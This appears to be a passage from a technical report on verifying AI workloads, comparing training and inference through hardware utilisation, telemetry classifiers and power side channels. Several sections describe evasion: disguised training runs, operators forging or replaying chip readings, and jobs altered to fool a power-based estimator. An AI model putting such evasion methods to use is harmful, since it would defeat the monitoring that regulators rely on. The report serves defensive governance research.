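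*Dissecting GPU Utilization* reports average utilisation of 92% for the main matrix multiplications when processing new prompts (prefill). If the clock slowed as much as it did on the H200, that would be 75% to 80% of peak FLOP/s. Attention averaged 56%, so utilisation over a complete prefill pass would be somewhat lower.

Many prompts, though, include text the chip has already processed. In a long conversation, it may have stored the results for earlier messages and only need to process the latest one. When the results for almost the whole prompt were already stored, the average for the matrix multiplications fell from 92% to 23%. Most real conversations would probably fall between the two.

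A chip that handles both phases can easily resemble one used for training. If it spent half its time on prefill at 60% and the other half on decode at 5%, it would average about 33%. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) reports 57% Tensor Core utilisation for a server running vLLM, a widely used inference program, which is higher than almost every training figure so far. The server used only 20% of its memory read bandwidth, which suggests that prefill made up much of the work.

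Engineers who plan inference services also expect fairly high utilisation. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) assumes 45% for prefill and 30% for decode on an H100, based on published benchmarks. The decode figure is optimistic for many services, because reaching 30% would take a batch of about 90 requests even if the chip read no stored context and used all of its memory bandwidth.

### How demand lowers inference readings

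Idle capacity has the opposite effect. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed six months of records from 155,410 GPUs at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Median SM utilisation for online inference was only 6%. Training had the highest utilisation of any type of work, though the records exclude the pre-training of the largest models, which usually runs on dedicated clusters.

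The 6% figure is weak evidence about language models, because older kinds of model, such as recommender systems, used about 70% of the online-inference GPU-hours. For Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, median SM utilisation was 26%. HFU would be lower, since SM utilisation can count a chip as busy while it waits for memory.

Demand for online inference varies with the time of day. Teams reserve enough chips for the busiest hours and for emergencies, so many sit idle at night. Training runs around the clock, which widens the gap in average daily utilisation between the two, but the gap may disappear during the busiest hours.

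Companies run inference offline to evaluate models or generate data, and this work made up 21.6% of Alibaba's workload, slightly more than training did. No user is waiting for an answer, so the operator can process requests in large batches and keep the chips busy. Offline inference is therefore likely to be harder to distinguish from training than chatbot inference is.

### What else moves the two ranges

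Some companies now run prefill and decode on separate machines. At Alibaba, the average number of GPUs serving language models this way rose from 1,041 to 3,841 over six months. Separation makes decode machines easier to tell from training, because they no longer do the prefill that raised their average utilisation. But it makes prefill machines harder to tell from training, because almost all their work is compute-bound.

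Speculative decoding can raise the measured HFU of decode machines. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. If the large model checks five positions for each of 32 requests, it uses each weight 160 times per read. The ceiling on HFU rises from 11% to 54%, before accounting for the time spent reading stored context. The arithmetic for wrong guesses also counts towards HFU, even though those guesses produce no text.

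Mixture-of-experts models tend to lower utilisation in both training and inference. Suppose a model has 128 experts and uses eight for each token. With 32 requests in decode, each expert handles two tokens on average, so the chip reads many weights for very little arithmetic. The utilisation ceiling for the expert layers is under 1%, compared with 11% for a model that uses all its weights. Even during prefill of new prompts, *Dissecting GPU Utilization* recorded only about 32% for the expert layers, about a third of the figure for ordinary layers. Training has a similar problem, which may help explain Beam's 21% utilisation, since Beam also activates only some of its parameters.

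The effect of lower-precision formats on decode utilisation depends on whether the chip also uses them for arithmetic. If it stores weights in 4 bits but does arithmetic in 16 bits, it reads a quarter as many bytes, and the ceiling for 32 requests rises from 11% to 43%. If it also does the arithmetic in a smaller format, its peak FLOP/s rises. With 8-bit weights and 8-bit arithmetic, the two changes cancel out and the ceiling stays at 11%.

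Lower precision tends to reduce measured utilisation in training because it speeds up arithmetic but often not communication. Multiplication also speeds up by less than it should in theory. On a GB200, Pedersen and colleagues found that 4-bit multiplication was 6.1 times as fast as multiplication in TF32, an older and more precise format, although the official peak is eight times as high. As developers move to smaller formats, utilisation in training may fall towards the range of inference.

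### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for a utilisation test because it is training but spends most of its time generating text. Developers use it after pre-training to make a model better at tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model writes answers to a batch of problems, a grader scores them, and the software changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The writing step, called the rollout, is ordinary inference and consists mostly of decode.

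*History Rhymes* (2025) found that the rollout took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a programming model, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%. For a task in which another language model graded the answers, *RollPacker* (2025) reports 71% for the rollout, 7% for grading and 22% for learning.

Learning still accounts for most of the arithmetic, because it takes about three times as many FLOP per token as generation. If the model learns once from every token it generates, learning makes up three quarters of the operations. If learning also runs at 40% of peak and takes all the time that the rollout does not, then for the mathematics model it takes 9% of the time and contributes 3.6 percentage points to the job's HFU. The rollout contributes a third as much, or 1.2 points, so the whole job averages about 5%. The same calculation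 gives about 9% for the programming model, so both jobs would look like decode.

Uneven answer lengths are one reason the rollout uses so little of the hardware. In many systems, learning cannot begin until the model has finished its longest answer. *History Rhymes* found that the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout. Developers can reduce the delay by running generation and learning at the same time on separate chips. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one such run, in which 16 GPUs generated answers and eight trained the model on them.

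Learning can be hard to recognise even when it runs on separate chips from text generation. For the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025), 20 H100 machines generated text and eight updated the weights, but those eight spent 75% of their time waiting for data. If their utilisation was 40% while active, it would have averaged only 10% overall. A verifier could therefore mistake these eight machines for ones running inference.

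The paper states that, measured by GPU utilisation, this run used about five times as much compute for inference as for training. Its figures suggest ten times, since 20 machines were generating text while the equivalent of two were learning. For the smaller 7-billion-parameter model, which had seven machines generating and two learning, the same method does give the paper's ratio of 14.

*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) speeds up rollouts with speculative decoding, which should increase the arithmetic done for each byte read. Shorter rollouts would also mean that learning takes up a larger share of the time. Both effects would raise the job's average utilisation.

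Reinforcement learning can also use far too much compute for a verifier to ignore. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4, and puts post-training at about 10^26 FLOP. He also mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of its o1 model to generate training data for o3. Chips that generate such data run only inference.

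### Typical ranges

The table collects these figures, most of which are for H100s and similar chips. For figures given as MFU, HFU can be up to a third higher because of recomputation.

| Workload | Typical HFU | Limiting resource |
|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned training of large language models | 35–58% (measured, mostly as MFU) | Arithmetic, power and communication |
| Average large jobs in NVIDIA's sample | 12–35% (measured as MFU) | Often communication or software delays |
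| Training of very small or recommender models | 1–12% (measured as MFU) | Too little arithmetic per step |
| Prefill of new prompts | 45–80% (calculated from benchmarks and counter readings) | Arithmetic |
| Prefill when nearly all of the prompt is in storage | About 23% (measured, main matrix multiplications only) | Memory bandwidth |
| Decode with one request | 0.3% useful, about 3% with eightfold padding (calculated) | Memory bandwidth |
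| Decode with 32 requests | At most 11% useful (calculated); 22–35% on counters (measured) | Memory bandwidth |
| vLLM server in *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* | 57% (measured) | Probably arithmetic during prefill |
| Qwen models at Alibaba | Below 26% for the median (measured as SM utilisation) | Memory bandwidth and uneven demand |
| Reinforcement learning on shared chips | 5–9% (calculated) | Memory bandwidth and waiting for long answers |
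| Reinforcement learning, chips used only for learning | About 10% (calculated) | Waiting for generated text |

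## Classifying a workload from its utilisation

The simplest test labels a job as training if its HFU is above a chosen threshold. Because the HFU ranges of training and inference overlap, the test misclassifies some jobs even when nobody is trying to deceive the verifier. The number of errors depends on the threshold and the size of the overlap.

### A single threshold

The test can miss training or wrongly flag another workload as training. Raising the utilisation threshold reduces these false alarms but makes the test miss more training.

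Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list HFU among "speculative differences" between training and inference. Their example is average utilisation of 40% for training and 20% for inference, and they note that companies mostly don't publish figures for their production systems.

Averages alone don't determine the error rates, because these also depend on how widely the readings vary. Suppose that both sets of readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, so that about two thirds of them are within 12 points of the average. The 12 points are invented, but they show the trade-off:

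| Threshold | Training missed | Inference flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 50% |
| 25% | 11% | 34% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 35% | 34% | 11% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% |

To catch 90% of training workloads, the verifier would have to set the utilisation threshold just under 25%, which would also wrongly flag about 35% of inference workloads. If the standard deviation were only 6 points, a threshold of 30% would miss less than 5% of training and wrongly flag less than 5% of inference.

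Real readings are harder to separate, because utilisation during inference doesn't follow a single bell curve. Prefill often has higher utilisation than training, and decode usually has lower. With a threshold of 30%, a verifier would catch well-tuned training runs but miss some of the largest jobs that Pedersen and colleagues measured, which averaged 12% to 14%. The same threshold would flag machines that only do prefill as training, and also the vLLM server that ran at 57%.

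A threshold of 10% would catch more of those large jobs, though probably not reinforcement learning on shared chips. It would also flag an ordinary chatbot that handles 32 requests at once. A threshold of 60% would miss nearly all training and still flag some prefill. Counting only readings between 30% and 60% as training wouldn't help much either, because a chip that alternates between prefill and decode can easily average 33%.

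### The closest tests of the idea

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists as an open question whether signals such as processor utilisation can reliably separate training, inference and non-AI work. No published study seems to have measured the error rates of HFU yet. The closest is a test of arithmetic intensity, which limits how high HFU can go.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with more memory. The arithmetic intensity of 101 of them (35.3%) fell within training's range. Prefill using 32-bit numbers with GPT-2, an early language model, matched training almost exactly. Some image classifiers entered training's range once the batch was large enough, and a newer type of image model was in that range even when processing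 one image at a time. Decode stayed limited by memory.

Rahman and Tajdari deliberately chose corner cases, so their 35.3% does not estimate how often a real data centre would set off false alarms. Their mix of workloads is very different from a chatbot company's. Only 30 of the configurations were decode, while well over a hundred used image models. The language models were small and old, and the training runs used for comparison used 32-bit arithmetic, whereas developers now mostly train in 16 bits or fewer.

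Jobs with the same arithmetic intensity can also have very different HFU, for example if one spends half its time waiting for other chips. HFU might therefore distinguish some of the 101 configurations from training, but fail to distinguish some of the other 185. Still, overlap this common casts doubt on any test that relies on a single level. Rahman and Tajdari concluded that a classifier has to follow a job over time.

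Monitoring tools that engineers already use have the same problem. KempnerPulse, a dashboard from Harvard's Kempner Institute, sorts each GPU into one of 12 categories every time it refreshes, but none of them separates training from inference. The institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* defines "tensor-heavy compute" as at least 50% tensor pipe activity and at least 60% SM activity, and describes it as "DL training or large-scale inference". The next category starts at 15% tensor activity and 40% SM activity.

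The 70-billion-parameter training run from the earlier example, with tensor activity of 72%, would probably fall into the first category with the vLLM server. Many of NVIDIA's less efficient training jobs would fall into the second with the chatbot. The tool is meant for engineers who want to know what is slowing down a chip, and these categories are fine for that purpose.

KempnerPulse also combines four readings into one score, which would be a worse test than HFU. By default, SM activity and tensor activity each contribute 35%, memory activity 20%, and the share of time the GPU is doing anything 10%. A training chip might have SM activity of 80%, tensor activity of 50% and memory activity of 40%, while a decode chip might have 90%, 5% and 80%. If both are always running something, they score 64% and 59%, despite the tenfold difference in tensor activity.

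*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) sorted 75,703 jobs from one month on the American supercomputer Perlmutter by whether arithmetic or memory limited their speed. It didn't try to identify training. Memory-bound jobs tended to use more energy than compute-bound jobs with similar GPU-hours, so a verifier should be careful about treating high power draw as a sign of heavy arithmetic.

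### Following telemetry over time

Classifiers that follow several signals over time have done much better. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen et al., 2022), an early project, released records of 3,430 jobs and challenged researchers to identify which of 26 neural network designs each job was running from seven GPU metrics recorded over 60 seconds.

Their own best result, 93%, came from a method that reduced each minute of data to 28 numbers describing how the readings varied, separately and together. The same method scored only 82% on the first minute of each job, perhaps because most jobs start by loading data in a similar way. All the labelled jobs were training, so the challenge didn't test whether the method could recognise inference.

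Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier specifically to detect training. It uses nine readings that NVIDIA's standard management software provides once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over the connection to the host computer. HFU isn't one of them, and "GPU utilisation" can't be used in its place.

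They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Their software cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each. Most features are simple statistics, such as the average and spread of a reading. Others measure whether a reading repeats, by comparing it with itself a few seconds later or by looking for regular cycles in power draw.

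The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the classifier combines the trees' results by vote. On runs not used to build it, its accuracy was 98.2%. It correctly identified 98.90% of training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other windows as training. Using 5-second windows barely changed the accuracy.

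Nearly half of the training runs behind these figures were disguised, so the figures slightly understate the classifier's accuracy on undisguised workloads. It made no mistakes on new, undisguised runs from GPU models in its training data. It was also almost perfect on a GPU model missing from that data, as long as it had been trained on the other eight.

Those tests are fairly easy, though, because the training data could include other runs of the same workload. When Rahman and Tajdari held out one whole workload at a time, accuracy on undisguised workloads averaged 97.6%. This figure is more relevant to a verifier, who will often face workloads that nobody has recorded.

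The classifier meant for actual use works in two stages. The first separates AI from everything else using all the features. The second separates training from inference without using the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, which leaves mostly the shape and rhythm of the readings.

They removed the levels because a classifier might otherwise memorise the typical power draw or memory use of particular models and chips. A fixed HFU threshold has a similar weakness, since a typical reading depends on the chip, the number format and the quality of the engineering. However, the headline accuracy seems to come from a one-stage version that kept all 166 features, so it doesn't show how well the second stage works alone.

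The performance of a simpler method also counts against an HFU threshold. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights and checks whether the total exceeds a cut-off, reached only 89.8% on the same data, even with 166 features to the threshold's one. The comparison is indirect because HFU was not among those features, but it suggests that much of the useful information is in how the signals combine.

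Rahman and Tajdari also give a physical reason to expect detection to work. They argue that training must use about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, because it requires more arithmetic. But a verifier doesn't know how many tokens a chip is processing, and a chip doing prefill can match the power draw of training by processing tokens three times as fast.

They also say they did not test inference for many users at once, which is how companies run chatbots and where the overlap is likely to be worst. The 3.06% could therefore be much too low for a busy service.

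### Power draw and the optimizer update

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, classified workloads from a single signal, the current flowing to an H200 through its power cables. A probe clamped around the cables took about 10 million readings per second, in five-second recordings. The 930 undisguised recordings cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen, compared with 55% for labelling everything as training.

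The probe registers only changes in current, so it can't measure the average level. The 30 features also don't depend on the size of the signal. The classifier therefore worked without anything resembling an HFU reading.

The classifier identifies training mostly by the optimizer update. The current stays fairly flat during the forward and backward passes, then dips briefly during the update. This dip recurs at every training step, and inference has no similar pattern. Most of the signal is at low frequencies, and when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, accuracy fell by two points.

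Every inference run behind the 97% figure consisted of prefill-style forward passes, with the same batch size as training and no decode. This made the test harder in one way, because this kind of inference is the most similar to training. An HFU threshold would probably have done badly on these recordings. But most chips that serve a chatbot do both prefill and decode, or only decode, and the study didn't test how often the classifier would mistake decode for training.

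Every training recording also contained at least one complete optimizer update, but a five-second recording of a large run might not. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each training step of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, took 6.2 seconds. About one in five five-second recordings of that run would have missed the update. A verifier could avoid this by recording for longer.

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results together, so power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no steady rhythm because requests keep arriving and finishing at different times. The rhythm of training may even be visible from outside the building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for it in a whole facility's power draw in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026).

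Their method follows the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms on 1% of windows without a large training run, and it needs only two meter readings per second. However, all the data was simulated, and the researchers had to choose how strongly the power draw of inference fluctuates. The method also detects any non-training load with a similar cycle.

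### Unfamiliar workloads

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used new recordings from an H200 to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one that had learned only from undisguised work labelled 2.4% of honest prefill as training, while the one that had also learned from disguised training labelled 100% of the same prefill as training. A verifier could not have determined in advance, from the classifiers themselves, which one to trust.

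The new recordings came from a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than any in the classifiers' training data, and the measuring equipment was set up differently. A real verifier would regularly face such differences. When Kimpson trained a similar classifier on data that included prefill from the same chip, it flagged only 4% of prefill, although he measured this on recordings from the training data.

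He proposes testing instead whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. The verifier first records the declared workloads on the operator's own chips, then flags anything that looks different. This needs no examples of training. After learning from decode, prefill and idle time, the system flagged every recording of honest training.

But the system can't distinguish training from any other undeclared activity, and its alarm was on 99.8% of the time during ordinary non-AI work. The recordings must also cover everything the operator declares. When Kimpson left prefill out of them, the system flagged all prefill activity. An operator with hundreds of models and constantly changing demand would have to record much more than Kimpson did for one small model.

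Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among their training runs. If a reinforcement learning job runs the learning on separate chips, most of its chips might never perform an optimizer update. Ansari warns that classifiers work only while training and inference have distinct signatures, and that the two may grow more alike.

### When training is rare

Even a small false-alarm rate can be a problem if most readings come from inference. Suppose a verifier takes 10,000 readings, 500 of them from training. An HFU threshold catches 90% of the training readings and raises false alarms on 35% of the rest, as in the bell-curve example. The 35% is an assumption, since nobody has measured it. The classifier has the recall and false-alarm rate that Rahman and Tajdari reported.

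| | HFU threshold | Telemetry classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training readings caught, out of 500 | 450 | about 494 |
| False alarms, out of 9,500 | 3,325 | about 291 |
| Total flagged | 3,775 | about 785 |
| Share of flagged readings that are training | 12% | 63% |

A verifier using the threshold would investigate more than a third of all readings, and seven out of eight of those would be false alarms. The classifier is right about 97% of the time on this mix, but more than a third of the readings it flags would still be false alarms.

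In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.4% of the windows that the classifier flagged as training were training. Their figures imply that a little over half of the windows came from training, a far higher share than a verifier is likely to see at a company that mainly serves users. If only 10 of 10,000 windows were training, about 3% of the classifier's flags would be correct.

Repeated readings can reduce false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only if it flags three out of five consecutive windows. If errors were independent across windows, this rule would cut a false-alarm rate of 3.06% to about 0.03%, but a rate of 35% only to about 24%.

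Errors are unlikely to be independent, especially with an HFU threshold. A server that spends all day on prefill might show 60% HFU in every window, so the threshold would misclassify it as training every time. Averaging over many readings reduces random noise, but it would not correct this error because the server's utilisation really is high.

False alarms also increase with the number of chips. A classifier that Kimpson had fitted to one GPU raised three false alarms in just under half an hour of honest decode on that GPU, or about six per hour. The sample is so short that the true rate could be as high as 16 per hour. His check against declared work raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, though the chip was idle for most of that time. Even that rate would produce more than 100 false alarms per hour across 1,024 chips if the verifier treated each chip separately. It would make more sense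 to combine the readings from all the chips working on the same job.

### Sorting jobs by size

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, want cloud providers to notice when a developer splits a training run into pieces that are each too small to report. A provider needs to know only which jobs could be part of a large training run, so Seferis and Fist accept many false alarms rather than require precise classification.

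A job counts as "training" if the customer declares it to be. Otherwise the provider compares it with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines. A job that reaches all three is "training", one that reaches one or two is "potentially training", and one that reaches none is "non-training". The provider then adds up each customer's jobs in the first two groups and refers the customer for inspection if their combined operations or operations per second are too high.

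Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 operations for the first threshold, a hundredth of the 10^26 in the American rules, so that the pieces of a divided run still exceed it. They would set the second low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. For a run of 10^26 operations over three years, that is about 10^18 operations per second, roughly the combined peak of 1,070 H100s. They give no number for the bandwidth threshold, but suggest basing it on the fastest connections between GPUs.

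Seferis and Fist mention utilisation among the measurements that providers can already collect, but none of the three thresholds in this scheme applies to it. Utilisation could still affect the result through the count of operations, which they base on a job's "theoretical" operations. They don't define that term, but it probably means the number of chips multiplied by their peak rate and the running time.

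In 90 days, 1,024 H100s running at peak could carry out 7.9×10^24 operations, far above the threshold. At an HFU of 5%, which is plausible for reinforcement learning, they would carry out 3.9×10^23. A provider that counted actual operations would find the job below the thresholds for both total and rate, and might label it "non-training". Counting at peak avoids that mistake because a low HFU reading doesn't lower the count.

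However, a job's size is weak evidence of whether it is training or inference. Anyone who rents 1,024 H100s for 12 days can pass 10^24 operations at peak throughput, so a large chatbot service would be labelled at least "potentially training". If its machines also had fast enough connections, it could be labelled "training". Seferis and Fist think this is acceptable because only a few companies can afford frontier training, and an unnecessary inspection does less harm than a missed training run.

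A provider could use HFU to decide which flagged customers to inspect first, but a low reading would not be enough to clear a customer, because the largest jobs in NVIDIA's sample would have passed as inference.

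## Who can take the reading, and whether it can be trusted

HFU depends on two readings from each chip, tensor pipe activity and clock speed, and only software on the same machine can read them directly. A verifier without that access has to estimate HFU from power or do without it. The machine's owner has the best access to the readings, but can also change what the software reports and may have the most reason to lie.

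### Four levels of access

A verifier who gets closer to the chips learns more about their utilisation, but also more about the customer's work:

| Level of access | HFU | Cost | What it reveals about the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the building (site power) | A guess | A meter for the whole site | Almost nothing |
| Inside the facility (rack power, network traffic) | A rough estimate from power | Low for meters, high for devices that intercept traffic | Size and timing of jobs, or their contents if the verifier intercepts traffic |
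| On the host machine (chip counters) | A direct reading | Low | Efficiency and timing of each job |
| Inside the job (code and model) | An exact calculation | Consent or a legal order | Nearly everything |

A meter on a site's power supply measures the combined draw of the chips, ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling, across all the jobs running there. Even if a verifier could work out an average HFU of 30% from that total, every chip might be running at 30%, or half might be training at 55% while the other half generate text at 5%. The method that Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated for whole facilities avoids this problem by looking for the rhythm of training rather than the level of utilisation.

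Heim and colleagues report that cloud providers already record power use and the traffic between machines inside their facilities to keep their services running. They base this on providers' privacy policies and six interviews from October 2023 to February 2024. Traffic data helps a verifier identify which machines are working on the same job, and so which chips' utilisation to average, but it doesn't measure utilisation itself.

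*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a more intrusive option, in which devices intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the work the operator declared. Operators could fit some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

A provider can read HFU directly on the host machine. Heim and colleagues found that existing tools can collect utilisation data for a chip's cores and memory, and that some providers already do this. The tools can also count operations separately for each number format, which would show whether a reading came from 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. Providers don't usually monitor individual customers this closely, though, and Heim and colleagues want them to explain the practice in their terms of service.

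When customers rent "bare metal" machines and are responsible for all the software on them, the provider has difficulty reading the chips' counters. It still controls the network, and its billing records show how many chips each customer has and for how long. These records are the hardest evidence for a customer to falsify, but they don't include utilisation. They give an upper limit on the number of operations, and the provider has to assume a utilisation figure to estimate the actual number.

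A verifier with access to the code and model could calculate HFU and MFU exactly, but wouldn't need either, because the code shows whether the job updates the weights. Heim and colleagues consider requiring this access unacceptable. Providers look at customers' data only with permission, to keep the cluster healthy, or when legally required. Confidential computing, which runs code in a protected part of the hardware, might one day let a customer prove a single fact about a job without revealing the rest.

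### Why power gives only an indirect estimate

A chip's power draw rises with its HFU, but memory traffic raises it too. Roughly:

power = idle power + (energy per operation × operations per second) + (energy per byte × bytes per second)

A power meter measures only a chip's total draw, while HFU depends on how many operations the chip performs per second. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chip draws 100 watts when idle, up to 400 more for arithmetic and up to 200 more for memory traffic. At 400 watts, it could be doing arithmetic at 75% of peak with almost no memory traffic, or at 25% of peak with memory traffic at its maximum. Decode moves a lot of data for very little arithmetic, so estimating its HFU from power draw can give a figure that is much too high.

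The energy per operation also changes with the number format. Heim and colleagues note that power doesn't rise in proportion to performance, although calibrating for a particular device may improve the estimate.

One experiment tested how well calibration works on two V100s, which are older NVIDIA chips. The researcher trained transformers of many shapes on random tokens, running each configuration ten times, and kept the 88 configurations in which "GPU utilization" averaged at least 80%. To estimate the number of operations, the researcher took the energy the chips used above their idle level, subtracted the expected share for memory traffic, communication between the chips and fixed overheads, and divided the remainder by the energy per operation. The researcher fitted the estimator's constants on two thirds of the configurations, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random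 splits.

The median error in the FLOP count was 15.1%. Using power alone reduced it to 12.9%, and a small neural network that used all the signals reduced it to 10.4%. If a job's true utilisation was 40%, an error of 10.4% would put the estimate at about 36% or 44%.

The researcher also altered some jobs to mislead the estimator. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. An error that large would make 40% utilisation look like 24%, and a verifier using a 30% threshold would label the job as inference.

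Errors could be larger in a real data centre. Every test job was training on busy chips, so arithmetic and memory traffic probably rose and fell together. That may be why power alone was enough, but decode would break the pattern. The power readings also came from the chips' own sensors, which an operator could falsify. A separate power meter could in principle replace those sensors, but the researcher did not test one.

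Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to solve the related problem of predicting the best MFU a given workload could reach on a given cluster and how much power it should draw.

### Tools for reading the chip

The easiest tool to use is NVIDIA's standard management library, NVML, which supplied the nine readings for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. It works without special configuration on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016, and reading it once a second doesn't measurably slow the job. But the nine readings don't include tensor pipe activity, so they can't be used to calculate HFU.

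Tensor pipe activity comes from DCGM, NVIDIA's separate monitoring software for data centres. Rahman and Tajdari suggest DCGM's counters as an additional signal for a verifier. Pedersen and colleagues collected tensor activity from many of NVIDIA's own chips without changing anyone's software, which suggests that reading it takes little effort.

Profilers give much more detail because they examine each kernel separately, but they are far too slow to leave on. WAVE, a monitoring system from 2026, uses NVIDIA's Nsight Compute profiler to read 24 counters per kernel and identify different families of inference workload. Rahman and Tajdari put its overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, so an hour of work would take 13 to 54 hours.

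A verifier could still use a profiler for spot checks. Profiling a thousandth of a job's work would lengthen the job by only 1.2% to 5.3%. In a large training run, though, profiling one chip could slow the job nearly as much as profiling all of them, because the other chips would have to wait for its results at every step.

### Tenants and operators

Whether a verifier can trust these tools depends on who is trying to deceive it. A tenant, who rents chips, controls only its own software. The provider controls the operating system, the hardware and the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine between customers). A tenant can therefore change the provider's readings only by changing what the chips do. Bare-metal rental weakens this protection because the provider has no software running underneath the tenant's.

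An operator owns the machines and controls everything that runs on them, so its easier option is to change the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that it could report made-up values, or replay readings from an authorised job while a hidden one runs. A chip training at an HFU of 50% could then appear to be at 10%. A better classifier would not help, because the readings it received would be false.

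Many leading AI developers are operators themselves or have close ties to one. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited Google, which has its own data centres, and the financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. They argued that such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since developer and operator both benefit from fast progress in AI. Their suggested remedies include outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and direct inspections by the regulator.

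### Protections against forged readings

Rahman and Tajdari's results apply to an operator's chips only if the readings are genuine. They call for three protections:

- **A tamper-resistant read path.** The monitor must get its readings from a source the operator can't alter, such as firmware whose authenticity the chip checks when it starts up (secure boot).
- **Signed transmission.** A key held in the hardware signs each reading, so nobody can change it on the way to the verifier. Tying each reading to a fresh random number also stops the operator from replaying old ones.
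- **A verified monitoring program.** The hardware must prove that the monitor and its classifier are the approved versions. Otherwise an operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

Each of these is of little use without the others. For example, if an operator can forge a reading before the chip signs it, the signature only proves that nobody changed the forged reading afterwards.

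Current chips have some of the necessary parts, but no complete version of this system seems to exist. The biggest gap is in how the counters are read. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) report in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that software with enough control over the host machine can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log of its activity.

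The H100's confidential computing mode offers "basic telemetry sealing" for signed transmission, but it does not guarantee an accurate account of how much the chip was used. The verified program is the closest to being ready. Baker and colleagues describe some versions of secure boot and confidential computing as already common, because companies use them for ordinary cybersecurity.

An operator is much harder to defend against than the attackers these security features usually face, because it has the machines in its own building and plenty of time. Monfared and colleagues list repeated attacks on Intel's and AMD's protected environments, and a cheap attack that also works against NVIDIA's. NVIDIA states that its design doesn't cover advanced physical attacks. Baker and colleagues think a secure version would need hardware designs that are openly published and heavily vetted, and chipmakers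 would then have to adopt them. Chips that can't be made secure might have to be replaced.

### Checks that do not rely on the chip's own readings

The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used to measure the chip's current belongs to the auditor. It is a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that fits around the chip's power cables and picks up the magnetic field from the current. The operator can't use software on the machine to change the probe's output without changing what the chip does. But someone has to enter the building to fit the probe, the regulator would probably need to monitor it on site continuously, and it needs protection against tampering. So far they have tested it on only one H200.

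The coil registers only changes in current, so it can help identify training but can't give even a rough estimate of HFU. A sensor that also measured steady current would give average power, which a verifier could use to estimate HFU with the errors described above.

Rahman and Tajdari tried a simpler check on reported power. They connected a desktop computer with an RTX 5080, a consumer GPU, to a smart plug and ran 49 workloads. They then matched the plug's power readings to the GPU's reported power to within half a second. The plug measures the whole computer, so its readings should be higher than the GPU's, but the two should rise and fall together.

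In a data centre, a similar check would make it harder to replay readings undetected, since they would have to match the real power draw from moment to moment. It would be less effective against an operator who reported power honestly and falsified only tensor pipe activity, because the verifier would notice only if the false value was implausible for that power draw.

Monfared and colleagues go further and assume that neither the host machine nor the chip can be trusted. Their verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which arrives later if the chip is busy with something else. They tried several types of puzzle on H100s and the T4, an older and smaller NVIDIA chip.

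The puzzle most relevant to HFU consists of matrix multiplications, which compete with AI models for the Tensor Cores. On an H100, the researchers used matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. Each multiplication takes about 7×10^13 operations, or 0.07 seconds at the chip's peak rate. The verifier can check the result with far less work. Larger language models running on the same chip delayed the answers more, so the delay gives some indication of how much Tensor Core capacity is free. The researchers did not convert it into a utilisation figure.

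Another test checks whether someone is using the chip's memory. The verifier puts 60 gigabytes of random data in the H100's memory, then requests a calculation on that data at unpredictable moments. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data had moved to the host machine's slower memory. Running a 72-billion-parameter model pushed some of the data out and caused a visible delay.

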